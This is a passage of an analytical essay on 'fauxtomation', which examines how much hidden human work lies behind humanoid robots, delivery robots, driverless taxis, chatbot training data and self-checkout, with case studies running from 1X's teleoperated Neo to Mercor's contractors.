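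At launch, Neo could do very little alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example and suggests that tasks longer than 30 seconds were probably beyond it. 1X later announced a software update that it said would reduce human involvement, according to Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries*. But at the Robotics Summit in Boston in May 2026, a person standing off to the side was steering Neo, according to an AFP account relayed in Humanoid Guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits*. In July, 1X showed new hands that can sense touch and control their grip. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected the first robots to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators running them at first. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды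 наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described Neo as controlled by an operator in a headset.

Nobody seems to have called Neo "fauxtomation" either. It doesn't fit the definition Raicu gave *Scientific American*, which requires someone to hide the human work, because that work isn't hidden from the buyer. Taylor's older meaning fits better, since a person still has to fold the shirt, but now does it from somewhere else using a headset. At two minutes a shirt, the robot may even have added to the labour. BGR and Gizmodo both worry that a stranger can see into the customer's home, while Taylor would presumably have asked first about the stranger's pay.

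Other companies openly sell the work of human operators. Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, hires out remote workers to help with tasks that robots cannot yet manage, according to the International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026). Businesses that pay for this service know that people are helping the robots, although their own customers might not.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

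For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin spent more than 120 hours over two weeks among delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. One was a central business district with the city's largest urban robot deployment. The other, an area of homes and shops, had been a "smart city living lab" since 2019 and had more than 20 robots. The researchers walked alongside the robots and interviewed their operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses. They also questioned over 30 people who regularly shared the pavement with the robots, including delivery riders, cleaners and building managers.

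Operators followed the robots on foot, usually in casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd, so the robots appeared to travel alone. The operators carried phones and controllers for changing a robot's route or speed. They had to stay out of customers' sight, so when someone came to collect an order, the operator hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer got stuck. Operators drove the robots manually to their waiting places every morning and brought them back to charge at five o'clock. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy", a performance of self-sufficiency that depends on workers the audience does not see.

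Shop staff did another part of the work. A human rider comes in to collect the food, but a café owner had to carry each order outside and load it into the robot. Riders with a full box would balance a bag on their laps or hang drinks from the handlebars. With robots, staff had to split a big order between several machines, calling extra ones with an "SOS" button. The robots' app, which was separate from the shop's till system, recorded how long staff took and kept beeping if they were slow. One worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up with the alerts. Some owners, though, liked no longer having to deal with riders.

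Passers-by also made room for the robots. If a person stood in the way, a robot honked or asked to pass, but it went silently around dogs and boxes. Cheon and Shin call the resulting habit of yielding "robot privilege". Both districts were official test beds, where the government had exempted the robots from certain traffic and privacy laws. Large signs there advertised "autonomous driving". A salad shop owner said he took part for the publicity, not really for the money.

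Cheon and Shin liken all this human support to Taylor's fauxtomation. The comparison fits closely because the same street in Seoul had hidden workers, tasks shifted to other people, and a good deal of overselling.

Cheon and Shin argue that the robots rearrange labour without replacing it, but they did not time how long operators steered or compare their hours with those of the riders who would otherwise have made the trips. One facility manager said he could recognise a "test day" by the young man following the robot, which suggests that nobody followed it on other days. Riders did not regard the robots as competitors, because the robots were slow and seemed unable to work in the rain. Findings from two weeks in a state-backed showcase may not apply to a delivery firm that has to make a profit.

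### A year in a robotics laboratory

*Behind the Curtain*, published in 2026 by the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech, recounts a year spent with a team developing a humanoid robot that failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. The engineers cheered when it finally succeeded, jerkily and late at night, and they used one second of the footage in a demonstration video.

The essay also describes public events. At one conference, a speaker asked his humanoid for a hug, and it hugged him while an operator in a VR headset controlled it from just outside the audience's view. At a robot race, two engineers held up a frame to catch the robot if it fell, and two more steered it. The crowd applauded, and the camera operator kept the engineers out of the picture. In the laboratory, repairs often took from several days to two weeks. When asked why a four-legged robot had lost contact with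 its control system, two engineers laughed and said there were "thirty possibilities".

The essay does not use the word "fauxtomation", though the hug would be a clear example of it. It finds that the engineers helped to hide the work. Nobody had to order them to keep quiet, because they called the work "tinkering" and did not think it worth mentioning to outsiders.

But the essay treats repair, training and live control together as proof that machine autonomy is a performance, although they are different things. An engineer who spends a week repairing a robot has not done its task for it. If the robot later opens a bottle with nobody at the controls, the robot has opened the bottle. The hug was different because an operator was performing it through the robot.

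### Is exposing the operator enough?

Kalindi Vora and Neda Atanasoski, who have written together on race and robots, argue in *AI's AURA* (2026) that teleoperation is "not an embarrassing revelation" but part of how companies make the automated future seem inevitable. Most press coverage treats the operator as a secret that journalists uncover, which they think misses how the business works. Tesla, they note, openly hired "Data Collection Operators" to wear motion-capture suits and VR equipment and repeat the gestures that Optimus was supposed to learn. They also argue that the interface merges all these people into a single character, "the robot", so audiences keep responding to that character even when a person is partly in control.

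Like Taylor, they draw on Silvia Federici and the long history of unpaid housework. In their view, Optimus does not free anyone from that work. Tesla extracts the gestures of the people who do the work and turns those gestures into a product it owns. This helps explain why exposing the operator changes so little. It shows that the robot isn't autonomous today, but the company is selling the robot it hopes to train from today's recordings.

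Their argument is stronger on marketing than on engineering. Recordings do not guarantee that a robot will learn, and Tesla's shortage of data two years after "We, Robot" suggests that the automated future is much less certain than advertised. Some developers also doubt the method. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, Rudin (2026) warns against relying on it. He has a commercial interest in this view, because his company, Flexion, is building a rival approach in which robots learn by trial and error in simulation.

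Many engineers see nothing scandalous in this, because they consider an operator a normal part of training. The robot maker Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* accepts that "transparency is key" but argues that asking whether a robot is acting autonomously "misses the bigger picture". This is a reasonable defence of teleoperation in a laboratory, or in a warehouse where the client knows about it. It is weaker for a public demonstration, where the audience has often come to judge the robot's autonomy.

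It also depends on companies telling people, and they often do not. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known website, checked one video from each of ten popular posts by robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from the American company Figure, were labeled as showing an autonomous robot. One had partial labels, five did not indicate either way, and the site could not check the last. None disclosed when a person was steering. The sample is tiny, and a missing label does not mean there was an operator. Still, viewers have little to go on, and Hsu, in *A skeptic's guide to evaluating viral humanoid robot videos*, passes on the robotics researcher Dipam Patel's advice to assume remote control unless the makers explicitly say otherwise.

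The field shows signs of change. After its "We, Robot" event, Tesla released a video with labels showing what Optimus did autonomously. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper about the work people want robots to take over, urges roboticists to be mindful of the hidden labour that automation creates.

### What humanoids did alone in late 2026

By 2026 humanoids could walk, run and do backflips without an operator, but handling objects was harder. An interviewee told Nautilus that year that humanoids still could not tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. At the Boston summit humanoids mixed cocktails and folded laundry, but some demonstrations were teleoperated or followed a script. Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a robot dance assume it can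 do everything else a dancer can. He said many start-ups "kind of prey on that" to raise money.

Hurst's own company, Agility, shows how early the business still is. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of $2.5 billion. It had reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of the year, and a customer had confirmed only one of its sites, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Tesla has postponed customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027. Musk said the remaining problems were the hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*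 (2026).

Even so, sales are growing quickly. Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count reported by HumanoidMegaHub, and most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers had installed about 20,000 in 2025, but that only a few thousand were really working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment, which may require only a scripted dance. These figures don't measure how many hours each robot works without a person at the controls.

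## Does the word understate real automation?

A word for fake automation may lead people to underestimate the real kind. Three Marxist scholars made roughly this complaint about Taylor's essay within a year. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019), in *Inhuman Power*, treat AI as a technology that might let capital operate with little human labour. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, reports that they accuse several critics on the left, citing "The Automation Charade", of "minimizing" AI by dwelling on the people still involved in it. Khreiche does not mention the word "fauxtomation" in his account of the dispute, so they may object more to the essay's outlook than to its vocabulary.

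They share much of Taylor's politics, agreeing that automation "has an ideological function" and that employers use it to intimidate workers. They also criticise "maximizing" writers, such as Aaron Bastani in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, who hope to detach modern technology from capitalism. They concede that the spread of AI may stall.

### Three claims against the word

The objection is strongest as three separate claims. The first is that some human involvement does not make a system fake, just as a lift is still automatic even though an engineer services it. Retail Insight Network defended Just Walk Out by arguing that people who felt deceived by Amazon misunderstood how companies train AI models, since human labelling is a normal part of the process. That is a fair point about labelling, but it doesn't settle whether Amazon should have mentioned the reviewers.

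Another argument is that hidden labour can be temporary. In a passage Khreiche quotes, *Inhuman Power* grants that AI depends "for the moment" on data from large numbers of people, but says the aim is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". The people who clean the data may be helping to eliminate their own jobs. James Steinhoff, who co-wrote the book, described some ways this could happen in a 2021 DigiLabour interview, *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*. Companies can generate artificial data, train models in virtual environments, or use machine learning to design other machine-learning systems. He was discussing the industry's dependence on data, not Taylor. The reliance on hidden labour can also last longer than a founder hopes. *Inhuman Power* opens with Sanctuary, a start-up whose owner wanted to build robots with human-level minds. The company later published a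 defence of teleoperation.

The third claim is that critics who look for the person behind the machine will miss the people it has displaced. Steinhoff worried in the same interview that a focus on workers might "neglect the study of the technological capacities of capital", though he was referring to a group of labour researchers whose work he admired. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* similarly complains that the left's discussion of language models rarely considers how much they improve when trained at greater scale.

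The title of Luke Munn's book, *Automation Is a Myth*, seems to invite all three claims. But Munn says plainly that he does not mean automated technologies don't exist. He means that the changes have been "piecemeal rather than total" and affect some places, races and genders much more than others. A reviewer who agreed with much of the book still faulted it for dwelling on failures. Cars did replace horse-drawn taxis, after all, and lifts no longer need operators.

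Munn's introduction also has a good example of what the word can hide. It quotes a man, from a work called *Bullshit Jobs in China*, who spends his nights moving shared bicycles to where commuters will want them. He finds one wedged in a tree, and calls himself a "fauxtamaton". He has a point, because the app can't do this work. But the app does rent out the bicycles without a clerk, and that automation is easy to overlook when the focus is on the man who moves them.

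### Taylor's answer, and two stronger claims

Taylor's concessions about Kodak and Blockbuster partly answer this question. She also complains in *The Automation Charade* that "we mistake fauxtomation for the real thing", which implies that real automation exists. e-flux presented her essay as an argument that predictions of mass automation were overblown, and that claim could become outdated. Her argument about credit and pay is more durable, because moving work to someone else doesn't eliminate it. Customers who scan their own shopping are doing work that a cashier used to do, even if the cashier's job never comes back.

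Other writers have made broader claims, which Taylor's concessions do not defend. Crawford wrote that fauxtomation relocates human labour and does not directly replace it. The French sociologist Antonio Casilli goes further in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, citing Taylor's word for the idea that automation changes who does the work rather than taking it away. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025), David Nemer and his co-author say that hidden labour "does not merely supplement automation; it animates it".

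These statements go too far as general claims about automation. When digital cameras ruined Kodak, nobody else took over the work of making and developing film. Crawford's wording is easier to defend if it covers only cases that already count as fauxtomation, but then it is close to a definition and can't be used to judge how common such cases are.

### Does more automation need more human data?

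Casilli's second claim, in the same chapter, is easier to test. He argues that each advance in automation increases AI's need for data made by people, because models learn from the past and people have to keep them up to date. In an interview with Arets, in *The myth of automation*, he said that data work is not a temporary phase and gave a ballpark figure of 150 million data workers worldwide, and rising. He also noted that global unemployment has not risen as forecasters feared. That is evidence against mass joblessness, but machines can take over a great deal of work while the people who did it find other jobs.

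Spending on human data is growing. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, finds professionals to write and grade training material for AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About two-thirds of that revenue went to the contractors. The Information later reported, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, that the company also wants to sell to Chinese developers.

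Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that number held for the whole half-year, they earned an average of a little over $500 a week, which suggests that many worked part-time. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while Casilli gives a figure of $400 a *month* for data workers in Kenya. So hidden labour is not always badly paid, though it can be very insecure.

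*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网 about people who train AI to replace them, shows how insecure that work can be. It tells the story of "Katya", a writer who had moved from freelance journalism to content marketing, but found that AI had automated much of the work. Mercor then recruited her, through an interview with an AI called Melvin, to write questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed.

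Katya is both a displaced worker and a hidden one, and she is not unusual. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a training workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs and underemployed writers. Someone looking only for the human labor behind a chatbot would notice that Katya writes model answers, but might overlook that she lost her previous job.

None of this shows that each automated task needs more human data than before. A lawyer can write criteria for a good contract once, and a model trained on them may draft any number of contracts. Mercor forecasts that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Since contractors are its main cost, it seems to expect to use less human work per dollar of sales, or to pay less for it. That doesn't fit well with Casilli's rule, though it's only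 a forecast for investors.

Programming is a bigger problem for him. As 凤凰网 explains, a computer can check whether code runs and prints the right output, so models can learn it by trial and error. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write grading criteria. Even for these tasks, the method is changing. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments for models to practise in. Some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks, much as Steinhoff suggested in 2021. People still have to design them, which is different from grading every answer.

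### What happens to cashiers

The best evidence for relocation comes from shops. For *Pseudo-Automation*, Pegah Moradi, Karen Levy and Cristobal Cheyre interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 American states, all with at least a year's experience of self-checkout. They recruited the first ten through a workers' rights group and an online forum called "retailhell". They suspected that these cashiers might be unusually hostile to the machines, so they recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement. The two groups gave similar accounts.

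The cashiers described three changes to their work. At self-checkout they had to look after several customers at once instead of serving one at a time. Most of their contact with customers now began with a problem, such as a weight sensor that froze the machine when someone moved a bag. The ordinary tills became more tiring because shoppers with a few items went to the machines, leaving cashiers to serve those with full trolleys.

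The machines also create conflict between staff and customers, since attendants have to watch for theft while remaining friendly. Cashiers coped by blaming the machine, or by being exaggeratedly helpful to suspected thieves to keep an eye on them. None of this work existed in quite the same form before, so "relocated" seems too simple a word for it.

But the interviews also support the objection. The manager of a small shop on a military base asked for a replacement when one of his three employees retired. He got a self-checkout machine instead, and his general manager joked, "Here's your third employee." Customers now do the scanning, so Taylor is right that people still do the work, but the shop also has one fewer job. At a health-food shop, by contrast, the budget for checkout staff fell but nobody lost hours, because the shop had never found enough workers to use the full budget.

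The study can't show which outcome is more common. All but two of the 22 were still working as cashiers, so the sample largely leaves out anyone who lost their job to the machines. Even poor automation can destroy jobs. The study uses the term "so-so technology", from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, for machines that reduce the demand for workers without making anything much more productive or pleasant.

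### Waymo's remote workers

Waymo's driverless taxis are a mixed case. According to Just Tech, the company's chief safety officer told the US Senate in February 2026 that Waymo relies on remote workers in the Philippines when a car cannot resolve a situation alone. The testimony came weeks after a Waymo car struck a child near a school, and senators asked about safety and jobs. A TechSpot headline turned the testimony into an admission that Waymo's autopilot "is often just guys from the Philippines".

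The headline doesn't distinguish remote assistance from teleoperation. A remote assistant advises a car that otherwise drives itself, while a teleoperator drives the car. How much labour the cars save depends on how often they need advice and how long it takes. Suppose each car needed one minute of help an hour. One assistant could then replace up to 60 drivers, though somewhat fewer in practice because calls would overlap. If each car needed half an hour of help every hour, the assistant could replace only two.

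At the first rate, "fauxtomation" would be a poor description, although the assistants' pay and mistakes would still matter. Just Tech argues that remote labour makes it harder to establish who is responsible when an autonomous machine hurts someone, and that is true even if the machine rarely requests help.

### AI models that write code

Software provides the clearest evidence against the idea that automation only shifts work to other people. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that this length had grown from a few minutes to about an hour in two years. Models still failed half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks had answers that could be checked, but hidden work by remote contractors does not explain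 the increase.

When a programmer asks such a model for a program, the model writes the code and the computer runs it, though the programmer may still have to correct mistakes.

Human work went into this too, since people wrote much of the code the models learned from. Casilli could reasonably call that dependence on human data. But those people do not write the new program, and the programmer who asks for it is not hidden. Crawford's "relocates" doesn't fit here, because the typing has not moved to other people.

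### Bank tellers and cash machines

Taylor's own example of real automation is less clear-cut. She wrote that cash machines had made countless bank tellers obsolete. The economist James Bessen found that the average American city branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40% more city branches, and the total number of tellers did not fall. The US still had more than half a million tellers in 2010. By 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 400,000, probably in large part because customers had moved to online banking and banks were closing branches.

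For decades, cash machines took over tellers' work without reducing the number of tellers. They resemble the McDonald's kiosk, since at both machines customers enter a request that an employee used to take. Yet Taylor calls the cash machine automation and the kiosk fauxtomation. One difference is that the cash machine also counts out the money, while McDonald's employees still have to cook the burger.

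### Questions for judging a case

Four questions distinguish these cases better than the word "fauxtomation" does: what work people do, how often they do it, whether the company discloses it, and whether the amount of human work is falling.

| Case | What people do | How often | Disclosed? | Falling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checkout | Customers scan; staff fix errors and watch for theft | Every sale | Yes, customers do it themselves | No clear sign |
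| Just Walk Out | Label video and check some receipts | Disputed; reportedly 700 reviews per 1,000 sales in 2022 | Only partly | Amazon says so, without figures |
| Waymo | Advise cars that cannot resolve a situation | When a car needs help | Yes, in Senate testimony | Unclear |
| Chatbot training | Write answers and criteria | Mostly before the public uses the model | Seldom to users | Spending is rising |
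| Code written by AI | A programmer sets the task and corrects mistakes | At each task | Yes, the programmer does it openly | Models can complete longer tasks |

The answers don't always agree. Self-checkout involves human work at every sale, all of it visible, while a chatbot's trainers may be hidden even though it writes the letter by itself. A company can also fully disclose its workers' role and still pay them badly.

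The hardest question for outsiders is often whether the amount of human work is falling, because answering it takes at least two counts made the same way at different times, and usually only the company has them. Amazon had an internal target for its reviews, so it must have been counting them.
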